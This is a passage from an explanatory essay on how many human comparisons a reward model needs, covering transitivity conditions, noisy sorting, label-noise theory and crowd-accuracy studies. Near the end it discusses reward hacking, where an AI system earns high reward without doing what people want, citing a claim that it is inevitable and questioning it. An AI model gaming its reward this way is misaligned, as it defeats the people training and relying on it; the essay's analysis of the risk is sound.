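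A developer who doesn't have comparisons with known answers could ask evaluators to rate each other. In *Towards Group Learning* (2022), judges estimate an expert's accuracy by how often they expect to agree with the expert. A judge who is right 60% of the time agrees with an engineer who is right 90% of the time whenever both are right or both are wrong, which is 58% of the time. The same judge agrees with another 60% evaluator 52% of the time. Weights based on these agreement rates give the engineer about four times the other evaluator's weight, instead of the correct 5.4 times. A judge who is wrong more often than right would rank the engineer below the other evaluator, so the developer still has to assume that the judges are mostly right.

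All these savings also require independent votes, which Berend and Kontorovich call the only truly restrictive assumption in their analysis. Eleven specialists may be less independent than a thousand strangers. If the engineers all trained on a manual that underrates corroded bearings, they will make the same mistake, and their votes will carry too much weight for anyone else to outvote them.

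## How many comparisons does it take to find the best option?

Suppose the engineering firm has 1,000 candidate summaries of the bridge report and wants the best one, or a ranking of them all. We assume the summaries have no features that would let votes on one pair predict votes on a similar pair. A developer can then infer the better summary in an unpolled pair only from the ordering. For example, if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C.

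Research on this problem usually counts each vote as a comparison. Here, a comparison still means one pair of options, no matter how many votes a developer collects on it.

### Weak and strong transitivity

Take three options where a majority picks a over b and a majority picks b over c. Weak stochastic transitivity requires a majority for a over c as well, so that the majorities form an ordering. Strong stochastic transitivity also requires this last majority to be at least as large as the larger of the other two. In terms of edges, the conditions are

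weak: γ(a, c) > 0

strong: γ(a, c) ≥ max( γ(a, b), γ(b, c) )

Under the strong condition, a wider gap in the ordering never means a smaller edge.

The per-comparison majority assumption implies the weak condition, because it rules out cycles, but it doesn't imply the strong condition. In the earlier three-summary example, the best summary beat the damaged copy by only 51% to 49%, while the plain summary beat that copy with 99% of the votes. The strong condition would have required the best summary to get at least 99% of the votes against the damaged copy.

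A method that relies only on weak transitivity finds the majority's ordering, and the majority assumption is what makes that the true one.

### Sorting 1,000 summaries

Start with an edge floor of 0.1, so that at least 60% of the population is right on every pair, and allow a 1% chance of any mistake in the result. The simplest way to meet that limit is the union bound: the chance that at least one of several things goes wrong is no more than the sum of their separate chances. If k verdicts must all be right, each can have an error probability of δ/k, which takes

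ln(k/δ) / (2γ²)

votes per comparison. A developer who polls all 499,500 pairs needs 887 votes on each.

Sorting avoids most of these pairs. Merge sort, for example, splits the list in half, sorts each half the same way, and merges them by repeatedly comparing the best remaining summary in each. It needs fewer than n log₂ n comparisons, or about 10,000 here. No method can guarantee a full ranking with fewer than 8,530, because there are 1,000! possible orderings and no verdict is guaranteed to rule out more than half of those remaining. The pairs that merge sort compares depend on earlier verdicts, but the ranking is correct as long as the verdicts are right for every pair that an error-free sort would compare.

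A developer who wants only the best of 1,000 summaries can run a knockout tournament, which takes 999 comparisons. The best summary takes part in at most ten of them and wins the tournament if those verdicts are right, so the union bound has to cover only ten possible errors.

| Method | Result | Comparisons | Error allowed on each | Votes on each | Total votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poll every pair | Full ranking | 499,500 | 1 in 50 million | 887 | 443 million |
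| Sort | Full ranking | 10,000 | 1 in a million | 691 | 6.9 million |
| Knockout | Best summary | 999 | 1 in 1,000 | 346 | 346,000 |

The knockout needs even fewer votes if it allows more error in the first round, where half of its comparisons happen, and less in later rounds. Allowing an error of δ/2 in the first round, δ/4 in the second, and so on reduces the total to about 300,000 votes. With this schedule, the number of votes per summary no longer grows with the length of the list.

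Sorting can also improve on the union bound. Uriel Feige and colleagues showed in 1994 how to search a sorted list when any answer may be wrong. To insert a new summary, an ordinary binary search compares it with the middle of the list, then with the middle of the correct half, and so on, but one wrong verdict sends it to the wrong place for good. Their search keeps checking that the new summary belongs in the current stretch of the list and backs up a step if it seems not to. Because each step is more likely to be right than wrong, the search recovers from its mistakes without having to make every verdict nearly certain. According to Lou, Jin and colleagues (2022), in *Active Ranking without Strong Stochastic Transitivity*, the resulting number of votes for a full ranking is of order

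(n/γ²) · ln(n/δ)

and in the worst case no method can improve on this by more than a constant factor. Feige and colleagues assumed that every comparison has the same known edge.

### One vote per pair

Sometimes a developer can't poll a pair again, or has paid for only one label per pair. *Noisy Sorting Without Resampling* (Braverman and Mossel, 2007) studies this case with an edge floor, meaning that the better option's chance of winning each vote is above 50% by at least a fixed amount. One vote per pair isn't enough to recover the exact ordering with confidence. If every edge is 0.1, the vote between two neighbours in the ordering is wrong 40% of the time. The other votes don't show which neighbour comes first, because both have the same chance of beating each of the other summaries.

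The ordering that agrees with the most votes is still close to the true ordering. With high probability, no option is more than order log n places from its true position, and the total displacement is at most order n. Braverman and Mossel prove that order n log n well-chosen votes are enough to find such an ordering, but their algorithm's running time is n raised to a power that grows like 1/γ⁴. At an edge of γ = 0.1, 1/γ⁴ is 10,000, which makes the guarantee useless in practice. *Noise-tolerant, Reliable Active Classification with Comparison Queries* (2020), which adapts the algorithm for another purpose, identifies this running time as its main limitation.

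Much of the saving comes from choosing which pairs to poll. When N votes fall on randomly drawn pairs and all edges are equal, the method in *Minimax Rates and Efficient Algorithms for Noisy Sorting* (2017) leaves about n³/N pairs in the wrong order, ignoring constants and logarithms. It therefore needs about n² votes to reduce that number to order n, the level Braverman and Mossel achieve. With 100,000 random votes on our 1,000 summaries, each summary is compared about 200 times, but only about four of those comparisons are with the 20 summaries within ten places of it. The rest mostly confirm its rough position.

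### When most pairs look tied

All these figures rely on the edge floor. Without it, two adjacent options in the ordering may be so nearly tied that telling them apart would take an impractical number of votes. Researchers therefore usually look for a near-best option, meaning one that no other option beats by more than a chosen tolerance ε. With ε = 0.1, a summary is acceptable if no other summary would win more than 60% of the votes against it.

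*The Limits of Maxing, Ranking, and Preference Learning* (Falahatgar, Jain and colleagues, 2018) proves that, under weak transitivity alone, finding a near-best option among n still takes at least on the order of n² votes in the worst case, even though mistakes on near-ties no longer matter.

A developer who keeps a current champion and replaces it only when a challenger clearly wins can miss the best option, even with only three to choose from. Lou and colleagues give an example in which the true ordering, from best to worst, is 1, 2, 3. The better option gets 80% of the votes in the comparisons 1–2 and 2–3, but only about 50.1% in 1–3. Suppose option 3 starts as champion. The developer compares it with option 1, sees what looks like a tie, and discards option 1. Option 2 then beats option 3 easily and becomes the final champion, although 80% of evaluators would pick option 1 over option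 2.

The best option can be very hard to find in a longer list. Suppose each of the 1,000 summaries clearly beats the next one in the true ordering, and every other pair is so close to a tie that its votes look like coin tosses. Every summary except the best then has exactly one rival that clearly beats it, so only the best is acceptable. The developer doesn't know which 999 of the 499,500 pairs have a clear winner. After testing a tenth of all the pairs, they will have found about 100 of those 999 and ruled out about 100 summaries, and they will have little reason to prefer any of the other 900.

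Choosing pairs cleverly doesn't help much. If the developer finds that summary X clearly beats Y, they know Y isn't the best, but they still don't know which summary beats X. They also can't drop Y from further tests, because Y may be the only summary that clearly beats some third one. They can find such a clear win only by testing that pair directly, because any chain of other comparisons linking the two summaries includes pairs that look tied.

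Testing every pair works. The developer can poll each pair until the measured shares are accurate to within five percentage points, then choose a summary that gets more than 45% against every rival. The best summary should pass, and any summary that some rival beats with 60% or more of the vote should fail. By the union bound, limiting the chance of error to 1% takes about 2,440 votes per pair, or 1.2 billion in total, compared with 300,000 for the knockout with an edge floor.

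A better method might not save much in the worst case. Lou and colleagues conjecture that a hidden chain like this one requires order (n²/γ²) · ln(1/δ) votes, where γ is the edge between neighbours. For our summaries with γ = 0.1, that expression comes to about 460 million. They give a partial argument for the conjecture but not a full proof. The example is also extreme, because few real lists would contain exactly one clear rival for every summary.

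### Skipping the hard pairs

To get a full ranking, the developer has to settle each pair of neighbours, because verdicts on other pairs can't determine which of two neighbours is better. The order of every other pair then follows from the verdicts on neighbours. In the example with options 1, 2 and 3, settling 1–3 directly would take around a million votes, but a developer who polls all three pairs in parallel soon has clear verdicts on 1–2 and 2–3 and can stop.

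Lou and colleagues use this in a ranking method called Probe-Rank. It polls each pair in short rounds, starting with the pairs that have had the fewest. Whenever it reaches a verdict, it also infers any others that follow by transitivity. The number of votes depends on the edges between neighbours in the ranking, not on near-ties elsewhere in the list, but it includes an extra factor of n because the neighbours aren't known in advance.

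The best earlier method inserts options one at a time, as in binary search, and may get stuck on any near-tie it meets. Ignoring logarithmic factors, Probe-Rank needs fewer votes when the edges between neighbours are more than about √n times each option's smallest edge, or about 32 times for 1,000 summaries. In simulations with 10 to 100 options, Probe-Rank did much better than the older method when distant options were harder to compare than neighbours. When the strong condition held, the older method did better on the longer lists.

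### What more structure saves

A condition between weak and strong already removes the quadratic cost of finding a near-best option. Moderate stochastic transitivity (also called medium) requires the edge between a and c to be at least the smaller of the two edges between them:

γ(a, c) ≥ min( γ(a, b), γ(b, c) )

In the example where the champion method failed, this condition would require at least 80% of evaluators to pick option 1 over option 3. The developer would then have noticed option 1 when it first appeared. The 2018 paper by Falahatgar and colleagues gives a method for this condition, and the number of votes it needs grows only in proportion to n.

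Under the strong condition, the champion method works with little change. *Maxing and Ranking with Few Assumptions* (Falahatgar, Hao and colleagues, 2017) tests whether each challenger beats the current champion by at least ε or not at all. If the true edge is in between, either answer is acceptable. For 1,000 summaries, a tolerance of 0.1 and a 1% error probability, this takes about 2.4 million votes. For long lists, a more elaborate method in the same paper removes a factor of log n from the number of votes.

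Under strong transitivity, a full ranking can still require polling almost every pair. Falahatgar, Hao and colleagues construct a list in which the first option always beats the last and every other pair has an edge below 1/n¹⁰, which is 10⁻³⁰ for 1,000 summaries. Even an approximate ranking must put the first option above the last. Votes on the other pairs are nearly indistinguishable from coin tosses, so a developer who hasn't polled the first option against the last has no useful evidence about their order and gets it right only half the time. To reduce the error probability to 1%, the developer must be prepared to poll 98% of all pairs.

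A further condition, the stochastic triangle inequality, excludes this list. It requires the edge between a and c to be no larger than the sum of the edges between a and b and between b and c, so a large edge can't appear among options that are otherwise almost tied. Falahatgar, Jain and colleagues prove that under this condition and strong transitivity, a near-correct ranking takes on the order of n log n votes for a fixed tolerance. *Maximum Selection and Ranking under Noisy Comparisons* (2017) had come within a factor of (log log n)³ of that number.

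The Bradley–Terry model satisfies both conditions. It also makes random pairs more useful, because every vote helps estimate an option's score, and that score helps predict every comparison involving the option. *On the Sample Complexity of Rank Regression from Pairwise Comparisons* (Kadıoğlu, Tian and colleagues, 2021) cites a result that order n log n votes are enough to learn the scores under the Plackett–Luce model, which extends Bradley–Terry to rankings of several options.

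### When people's choices break the strong condition

People often violate strong transitivity when some options are easier to compare than others. *Moderate Utility* (He and Natenzon, 2023) describes a 1969 experiment in which Amos Tversky and J. Edward Russo asked prison inmates in Michigan which of two rectangles had the larger area. One rectangle was slightly larger than two others of equal area. The inmates picked it 85% of the time over the one with a similar shape, but only 67% of the time over the one with a different shape. They split their choices evenly between the two equal rectangles, so strong transitivity would have required them to pick the larger rectangle at least 85% of the time over each. This is useful evidence about evaluators because the question has a factual answer, and most answers were right in both comparisons with the larger rectangle.

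The same thing happens with gambles. Researchers adjusted a risky lottery and a safer one until each student was roughly indifferent between them. Students then chose a slightly improved version of the safer lottery over the original 95% of the time, but over the risky one only 78% of the time.

He and Natenzon prove that vote shares satisfy moderate transitivity exactly when they fit the formula

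share who pick a over b = F( (u(a) − u(b)) / d(a, b) )

where u measures the value of each option, d measures how different in kind the two options are, and F is an increasing function equal to one half at zero. (Their version of the condition differs slightly from the one above when edges are equal.) A given difference in value is harder to see when the options are less alike, which seems a reasonable description of summaries too.

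A 1992 review quoted by He and Natenzon found that people's choices often satisfy weak and moderate transitivity, with a few exceptions, but frequently violate strong transitivity. If evaluators of AI outputs behave the same way, a developer can hope to find a near-best option without the number of comparisons growing quadratically with the number of options. Even weak transitivity can fail, though. Lou and colleagues mention a study by Tversky in which people chose between similar gambles by payoff and between very different ones by probability. Switching criteria like this can produce cycles of preference.

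*Rank Aggregation under Weak Stochastic Transitivity via a Maximum Score Estimator* (Zhang and Chen, 2025) presents a method that works from votes already collected and assumes only weak transitivity. It chooses the ordering that agrees with the most votes. Zhang and Chen prove that the share of wrongly ordered pairs shrinks to zero as the number of options, n, grows, if there is an edge floor and the number of votes grows faster than n log n. They also prove that, when error is measured with less weight on close pairs, no method can improve on their error rate by more than a logarithmic factor. Finding the exact optimum would mean searching n! orderings, so they start from an approximate solution and try rearranging three neighbours at a time. In more than 95% of their simulations, the result agreed with at least as many votes as the true ordering did.

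Zhang and Chen compared this method with a Bradley–Terry fit on simulated lists of up to 500 options, with about two votes per pair on average. In one test, 75–85% of votes were right for options in the same group and 65–75% for options in different groups. With 500 options, the Bradley–Terry fit put about 18 times as many pairs in the wrong order as this method did. When the votes followed the Bradley–Terry model, this method made only about 1.8 times as many errors as the fit.

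A low share of wrongly ordered pairs doesn't guarantee that the best option comes first. If a ranking of 1,000 summaries puts the best one in 100th place and is otherwise perfect, only 99 of the 499,500 pairs are in the wrong order, or 0.02%.

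## How much data does a reward model need to judge pairs no one has voted on?

A reward model has to score text that nobody has voted on, so it must be able to learn about some pairs from votes on others. A perfect ranking of 1,000 summaries of one bridge report doesn't, on its own, help the model judge summaries of the next report. Votes on the first report can help if the model scores text by its features, such as length or whether it includes a recommendation, and if the developer limits the rewards the model can express.

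The VC (Vapnik-Chervonenkis) dimension is the usual measure of how flexible a class of rewards is. It is the largest number d such that the class can produce every possible combination of verdicts on some set of d pairs. Suppose a class contains only two rewards, one that prefers longer summaries and one that prefers shorter ones. It can produce either verdict on a single pair. On two pairs, it can pick the longer summary both times or the shorter one both times, but never one of each, so d is 1. For weighted sums of 1,000 features, d is 1,000. A class that can fit any verdicts on 1,000 pairs can fit wrong verdicts as well as right ones, so a good fit to those pairs is no evidence that the learned reward will judge the next pair correctly.

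*Towards a theory of inference-time alignment with unknown rewards* (Hanneke, Wang and Xu, 2026) defines a similar measure for rewards that mark each response as acceptable or unacceptable. It is the largest number of pairs for which, however we choose one response from each pair, some reward in the class accepts all the chosen responses and rejects all the others. A learner can reliably find acceptable responses exactly when this number is finite.

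### What a mistake costs in votes

Suppose a developer draws comparisons at random from some source and asks one random evaluator about each. Suppose also that some reward in the class gives the true ordering. Each vote is then a label that is wrong with probability 1/2 − γ, where γ is the edge on that comparison.

A model that gives the right verdict on a comparison disagrees with the vote with probability 1/2 − γ. A model that gives the wrong verdict disagrees with it with probability 1/2 + γ. The mistake therefore adds 2γ to the chance of disagreement. Averaging over all comparisons gives

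excess disagreement = average of 2γ(x) · [1 if the model is wrong on x, otherwise 0]

where the excess is how much more often the model disagrees with single votes than the true ordering does.

Under the per-comparison majority assumption, no term in this average is negative, so no reward agrees with votes more often than the true ordering does. This is why it makes sense to fit votes. The assumption fails on the bridge summaries, where the edge is −0.10. There, a wrong verdict lowers the chance of disagreeing with a vote by 0.2, so fitting the votes pushes the reward toward the wrong verdict.

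The identity also shows which mistakes are hard to detect. Imagine one reward model that is wrong on 10% of comparisons, all with an edge of 0.001, and another that is wrong on 0.1% of comparisons, all with an edge of 0.4. Their excess disagreements are

0.1 × 0.002 = 0.0002 and 0.001 × 0.8 = 0.0008

The votes favour the first model, although it makes 100 times as many mistakes. They would still favour it if its mistakes were about unsafe bridges and the other model's were about spelling, because the formula includes the edge but not how serious the mistakes are.

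### With an edge floor and without one

Learning theorists call an edge floor Massart noise, after the statistician Pascal Massart. They usually state it as a maximum error rate η, which is 1/2 − γ if γ is the floor. *Risk bounds for statistical learning* shows that when a developer picks the reward that disagrees with the fewest of n votes, its excess disagreement is at most about

d / (2γn)

ignoring constants and logarithms, once n is above roughly d/(4γ²). With a floor, every mistake costs at least 2γ, so the share of wrong verdicts is at most the excess divided by 2γ. To bring that share down to ε, the developer needs about

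n = d / (γ²ε)

votes, again ignoring constants. The familiar 1/γ² is still there, but the number of possible texts has gone, and d has taken its place.

Without a floor, the excess shrinks only like √(d/n), so reducing it to ε takes about d/ε² votes. In the worst case, no method can improve on this by more than a constant factor. The excess can also be small even when many verdicts are wrong, because mistakes on nearly tied comparisons add almost nothing to it.

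Take a reward built from 1,000 features. With an edge floor of 0.1, the formula gives 10 million votes for a model that is right on 99% of comparisons, about 150 times as many as Stiennon and colleagues published. Without a floor, the same 10 million votes give an excess of one percentage point. Now suppose 80% of evaluators are right on half of the comparisons and 51% on the other half. A model that gets all the easy comparisons right and all the hard ones wrong has an excess of

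½ × 0 + ½ × 0.02 = 0.01

so it meets the guarantee while being wrong half the time. The true ordering agrees with 65.5% of votes and this model with 64.5%. A developer who checks the model against fresh votes sees 64.5% and can't tell how close that is to the best possible figure.

There is technically a floor of 0.01 in this example, but using it to guarantee 99% accuracy would take a billion votes. If the developer already had the true ordering as a rival candidate, telling the two apart would take far fewer. They differ only on the hard comparisons, so about 13,500 votes on those would be enough, or 27,000 votes drawn at random from all comparisons. Most of the billion votes are needed to rule out every other reward in the class.

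A condition due to Alexandre Tsybakov allows slim edges but requires them to be rare. As *Risk Bounds for Embedded Variable Selection in Classification Trees* (2011) states it, the share of comparisons with 2γ ≤ t must be at most

C · t^(1/(κ − 1))

for some constants C and κ > 1. As κ falls towards 1, the condition approaches a floor. Suppose edges are spread evenly between 0 and 0.5, which satisfies the condition with κ = 2. The most mistakes a model can make for a given excess come from getting every comparison below some edge wrong. An excess of one percentage point then allows at most 14% of verdicts to be wrong, a great improvement on having no limit.

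According to *Margin-adaptive model selection in statistical learning* (2008), picking the reward that disagrees with the fewest votes achieves the faster rate wherever conditions like these hold, even if the developer doesn't know the floor. The developer does need to know the floor, or how rare slim edges are, to translate a small excess into a limit on wrong verdicts.

### When the computation is too hard

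These rates assume that the developer can find the reward that disagrees with the fewest votes, which can be very hard even with plenty of votes. When a reward is a weighted sum of features, how it ranks two options depends on which side of a flat boundary the difference between their features lies. Computer scientists call such a rule a halfspace and have studied how quickly an algorithm can learn one from noisy labels.

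The known fast algorithms guarantee only that the learned rule disagrees with little more than a share η of the labels, where η is the error rate on the worst comparisons. Suppose evaluators are unanimous on 99% of comparisons and split 60–40 on the rest. The true ordering then disagrees with 0.4% of votes, but the guarantee allows the learned rule to disagree with 40%. *Near-Optimal Statistical Query Hardness of Learning Halfspaces with Massart Noise* (Diakonikolas and Kane, 2020) gives strong evidence that these algorithms are nearly the best possible. Its result covers statistical query algorithms, which use the data only through estimated averages, as most standard methods do. *Optimal SQ Lower Bounds for Learning Halfspaces with Massart Noise* (Nasser and Tiegel, 2022) closes the remaining gap by showing that, in the worst case, such an algorithm needs more than polynomial resources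 to do any better than η, even if almost all the labels are free of noise. Under Tsybakov's condition, even doing better than a coin toss is hard unless the condition is close to a floor.

Well-behaved features make the problem easier, though the floor still matters. If the features follow a normal distribution and the boundary passes through the origin, as it must when swapping two options swaps the verdict, a polynomial number of queries is enough for any fixed floor. *Learning General Halfspaces with General Massart Noise under the Gaussian Distribution* (2021) proves that without a floor, the number is at least d raised to a power that grows with log(1/ε). If an adversary can corrupt the labels, the power grows much faster, with 1/ε². So assuming only that the majority is right on each comparison requires more computation than assuming a floor, but much less than allowing arbitrary errors.

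These results concern data built to defeat every method of a certain kind. They don't show how often ordinary training fails on real summaries.

### Many votes on few pairs, or one vote on many

If every label were right, a developer could find a suitable linear reward quickly by linear programming. That is one reason to ask several people about each pair and keep only the majority verdict. The cost is that the same budget covers fewer pairs. For the earlier example, with 1,000 features, 60% of evaluators right on every comparison, and a target of 99%, the formula gives:

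| Votes on each pair | Chance that their majority is right | Pairs needed | Total votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 10 million | 10 million |
| 5 | 68% | 3 million | 15 million |
| 25 | 85% | 840,000 | 21 million |
| 101 | 98% | 430,000 | 44 million |

Collecting one vote per pair takes the fewest votes in total, because the votes give information about more of the class and the fit averages out their errors across pairs. Collecting 25 votes per pair takes twice as many votes but only a twelfth as many pairs, which helps if pairs are expensive to produce. Pairs of AI outputs usually aren't, because a language model writes summaries far more cheaply than people judge them.

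Repeated votes have a further advantage if no reward in the class gives the true ordering, so that the fit must get some comparisons wrong. With single votes, a mistake at an edge of 0.4 counts 40 times as much as one at an edge of 0.01, so the fit tends to get the comparisons with slim edges wrong first. With the majority of 101 votes as the label, it counts only about six times as much. As the number of votes per pair grows, all mistakes approach equal weight. A developer who worries about subtle but serious errors might reasonably pay for extra votes, at least on the comparisons that matter most. On a comparison where most evaluators are wrong, though, extra votes only make the wrong label more certain.

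Developers can collect some of the votes during training. *Efficient PAC Learning from the Crowd* (2017) does this by using partly trained models to decide where more labels are needed. If clearly more than half of the labellers are always right, the average number of labels per example stays constant however accurate the final model must be, and the computation stays fast. That premise is much stronger than assuming a majority is right on each comparison, because it requires the same people to be right every time.

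### The edge in boosting

Boosting combines many weak rules into an accurate one, and its theory also uses the word "edge" for how far a rule's accuracy exceeds one half. The developer starts with examples whose right answers are known and trains a simple rule that is right slightly more than half the time. They then give more weight to the examples the rule got wrong, train another rule on the reweighted examples, and repeat. A weighted vote of all the rules decides the final answer. For this to work, there must be, for each reweighting of the examples, some available rule that is right with probability at least 1/2 + γ.

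By von Neumann's minimax theorem, boosting's condition holds exactly when some fixed weighting of the rules has an edge of at least γ on every example. The per-comparison majority assumption is a similar claim about evaluators, except that the weighting is already given, with every member of the population counting equally. Boosting has to find its weighting by checking the rules against correct answers.

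A developer who knew the right answer on the bridge summaries and many other comparisons might use boosting to give more weight to evaluators like the 40 who picked the accurate summary. Without right answers, the developer has to train on the votes, and boosting can't correct a wrong majority because the votes are its only source of labels. If the majority voted for the polished summary, boosting counts a rule that picks the accurate one as mistaken and raises the weight of that comparison until later rules pick the polished one.

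Hanneke and colleagues describe alignment as a boosting problem. Their weak learner is a language model that gives an acceptable response to each prompt with probability at least γ, which may be far below one half. With γ = 0.1, a set of 47 responses contains an acceptable one at least 99% of the time. They train a comparator on labelled responses and run a tournament to pick an acceptable response from the set. Here too the training labels are always correct, so they show how to improve an AI system's output but don't address evaluators' errors.

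Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, use "boosting" for something simpler that involves no reweighting. They generalise Siththaranjan and colleagues' proof that anonymous votes can't always show which option has the highest average reward. Their "boosting argument" splits the votes into m separate batches, runs the method on each, and takes the majority result. The bound for independent votes applies again, with runs in place of evaluators, so a method that is right 60% of the time would be right 99% of the time after 230 runs. In two of their three proofs, they show that no method can be almost always right, then use this argument to rule out modest success as well. The argument helps only a method that is already right more often than not on the problem at hand. If most evaluators are wrong, every batch tends to lead to the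 same error.

Their remaining proof shows how an edge can shrink toward zero while the right answer stays the same. If we replace 99% of a population with people who don't care about the choice and make the remaining 1% care 100 times as much, the average reward of every option is unchanged, but no edge can exceed 0.005. The same construction works with 99.9% or 99.99%, so no fixed number of votes is enough for every population. Shirali and colleagues conclude that developers need some information about who cast each vote.

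### Margin and connectivity

The rates so far assume that new pairs come from the same source as the pairs people voted on. But a developer may train a reward model on one kind of conversation and use it on another. In *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) work out how accuracy depends on how well the two kinds match when the data follow the Bradley–Terry model.

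The margin of a pair is the gap between its true scores. If the learned gap is off by less than the margin, the reward model still ranks the pair correctly, so a wider margin leaves more room for error. In the Bradley–Terry model, a margin of Δ means an edge of σ(Δ) − 1/2, so a narrow margin means a slim edge. Outside that model, the size of the margin may not match the size of the edge, as with the bridge summaries.

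Connectivity measures how much the training pairs reveal about the test pairs, which are the pairs on which the developer will use the model. For any two rewards in the class that differ on the test pairs, we can divide how much they differ on the training pairs by how much they differ on the test pairs. Connectivity is the smallest such ratio. If two rewards agree on every training pair but differ on the test pairs, connectivity is zero and no number of votes on the training pairs can distinguish them. This could happen if no training summary changed the condition attached to a recommendation.

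Together these give a lower limit on accuracy. For any k above zero,

accuracy ≥ (share of test pairs with a margin of at least k) − C / (k²λ)

where λ is the connectivity and C grows with the flexibility of the class and shrinks as votes accumulate. In simulations with 16 items, Pukdee and colleagues kept the true ordering but spaced the scores evenly, which widened the narrowest margins. Accuracy rose substantially when votes were few, and most of all on the closest pairs. In another simulation, low connectivity reliably went with poor accuracy, though high connectivity didn't guarantee good accuracy.

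They also trained simple linear rewards on 10,000 pairs from each of four public datasets and tested them all on UltraFeedback, a collection of general instructions:

| Training data | Average margin | Connectivity (× 10⁻⁴) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 10.8 | 3.3 | 74.0% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 10.5 | 0.9 | 74.8% |
| SHP | 8.8 | 15.1 | 78.4% |
| UltraFeedback | 11.3 | 9.0 | 82.2% |

HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF emphasise safety, so they cover the test questions poorly. SHP has the narrowest margins but does better than both, which suggests that coverage matters. Four datasets are too few to show much more than that, and connectivity doesn't explain why HH-RLHF does no better than PKU-SafeRLHF. The test labels came from another reward model, so accuracy here means agreement with that model.

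A developer can widen margins with a common method that generates N responses to a prompt, picks the best, and pairs it with one of the others. *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) shows that margins grow in proportion to N, but connectivity can fall exponentially. When N is large, nearly every pair includes a top response, so few pairs compare middling responses with each other. In the paper's simulations, a large N worked best with little data, but N = 2 did at least as well with about 8,000 pairs or more. On real prompts, N = 2 matched a large N with enough data but did not beat it.

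Pukdee and colleagues recommend a large N when human labels are scarce, on the ground that a tournament finds the best of N responses in about log₂ N comparisons. A tournament actually takes about log₂ N rounds and N − 1 comparisons, or 15 comparisons when N is 16. In their test on real prompts, 2,048 pairs with N = 16 gave the same accuracy as 8,192 pairs with N = 2. If people had picked the best responses by comparing two at a time, the first dataset would have taken 30,720 comparisons and the second 8,192. A large N saves human effort only if evaluators can pick the best of many responses at a glance, which Pukdee and colleagues think may be possible with images but which seems much less likely with summaries of a forty-page report. Their experiments also used a reward model that always picked the response it scored highest, whereas human evaluators would sometimes pick the wrong winner.

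### Rare comparisons

A model that is right on 99% of comparisons can still be wrong on every comparison of a particular kind, if that kind makes up no more than 1% of the total. Suppose that one comparison in 10,000 involves an error that could injure someone. To guarantee that the model is right on nine in ten of these, the developer has to reduce ε to 1 in 100,000. With 1,000 features and an edge floor of 0.1, the formula gives 10 billion votes. If the developer can sample only from such comparisons, a million votes are enough. Someone has to recognise or write the dangerous cases, but that doesn't require votes.

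Nayebi (2026), in *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment*, reaches a similar recommendation with a different argument. He models people and AI systems that exchange messages until they roughly agree on how good each outcome is. In one family of procedures, they first draw random samples from each other's prior beliefs. Nayebi proves that if two participants' prior beliefs differ by a small amount ν, such a procedure may have to draw on the order of 1/ν samples before the first message. When the difference concerns a single rare outcome, ν can be exponentially small in the number of possible situations, which makes the number of samples exponentially large.

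From this Nayebi concludes that reward hacking, in which a system earns a high reward without doing what people want, is "globally inevitable". He advises developers to concentrate oversight on the situations where errors would do the most harm. The advice seems sound, but the proof doesn't establish inevitability, because it applies only to one kind of procedure and to beliefs chosen to make that procedure fail. A reward model might judge a rare comparison correctly because the comparison shares features with common ones. For example, a model that has learned to penalise false conditions in ordinary reports might also penalise one in a report on an unsafe bridge. The votes don't guarantee this, and errors that are rare in a random sample may become common once an AI system is trained to seek high rewards.

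## Are real groups right more often than wrong?

On average they usually are. But where experimenters know the right answers, they keep finding comparisons on which most people are wrong.

Stinson, van den Bosch and colleagues (2025), in *Collective inference of the truth of propositions from crowd probability judgments*, tested 376 people on a pool of 1,200 general-knowledge claims, half of them true and half false. People had 20 seconds to say how probable a claim was. Each claim can be treated as a comparison between two options, "true" and "false". A single person was right about 62% of the time. The majority was right on nearly 70% of the claims and wrong on about 360 of them.

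Some of those 360 may have been close votes that a larger sample would have turned round. For the per-comparison majority assumption to survive, though, this would have to be true of all 360. It is easier to believe that accuracy varied a lot between claims. If 74% of people were right on seven claims in ten and 34% on the other three, for example, a single person would be right 62% of the time and a very large group 70% of the time. (Many other patterns fit the same two averages.)

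These figures don't apply directly to people who judge AI outputs. Twenty seconds is very little time, and examining a general-knowledge claim more closely doesn't show whether it is true, whereas an evaluator can check a summary against the report it summarizes. Still, if a reward model were trained on these majority verdicts, three in ten of its labels would be wrong.

### Betting on favourites

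Some majority errors are predictable. In a point-spread bet, the bookmaker handicaps the stronger team, so with a spread of seven points, a bet on the favourite pays only if that team wins by more than seven. An accurate spread makes the two sides about equally good bets.

In *Intuitive Biases in Choice Versus Estimation*, Simmons, Nelson and colleagues (2011) raised the point spreads to make the underdog the better bet, and had American football fans stake more than $20,000 over a season. According to a press release on the study, *Does the wisdom of crowds prevail when betting on football?* (2010), the fans predicted the favourite 89% of the time. Even when the researchers warned them that the spreads were too high, they did so 83% of the time.

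How often this makes the crowd wrong depends on what counts as the right answer. Suppose favourites beat the raised spread 45% of the time and the crowd backs every favourite. Judged by the results, the crowd is right 45% of the time, but judged by which bet was better before each match, it is wrong every time, because the underdog was always the better bet.

Simmons explains the error on the blog Data Colada. People first ask which team will win, and the answer is usually the favourite. This first impression ignores the spread, and they rarely revise it. According to *Intuition speed as a predictor of choice and confidence in point-spread predictions* (2019), people often hold such intuitions with great confidence. Giving more weight to confident votes would therefore be a risky way to correct this crowd.

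Practice didn't help either, as the bias grew over the season. Simmons and colleagues suggest that the fans explained their wins and losses in ways that reinforced intuitive choices. But when the fans estimated the points difference instead of picking a side, their predictions were unbiased and more accurate. So they knew enough to bet well, but didn't use that knowledge when asked to choose between two sides.

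A developer could similarly ask evaluators of the bridge summaries under what conditions the bridge would close according to each summary and according to the report, rather than which summary is better. Evaluators who picked the polished summary for its prose might then notice that it gives the wrong condition.

### Pooled diagnoses

Medicine supplies much of the good news about groups. In *Analysis of Collective Human Intelligence for Diagnosis of Pigmented Skin Lesions*, researchers pooled the answers of non-experts who had diagnosed skin lesions from images:

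| Who made the diagnosis | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| One non-expert | 58.6% |
| Four non-experts | 64.9% |
| Eight non-experts | 68.5% |
| One expert | 68.4% |

Here, non-experts were right more often when they were confident (61.4%) than when they weren't (51.9%). Pooling eight unconfident answers gave 59.3% accuracy, barely better than one ordinary answer.

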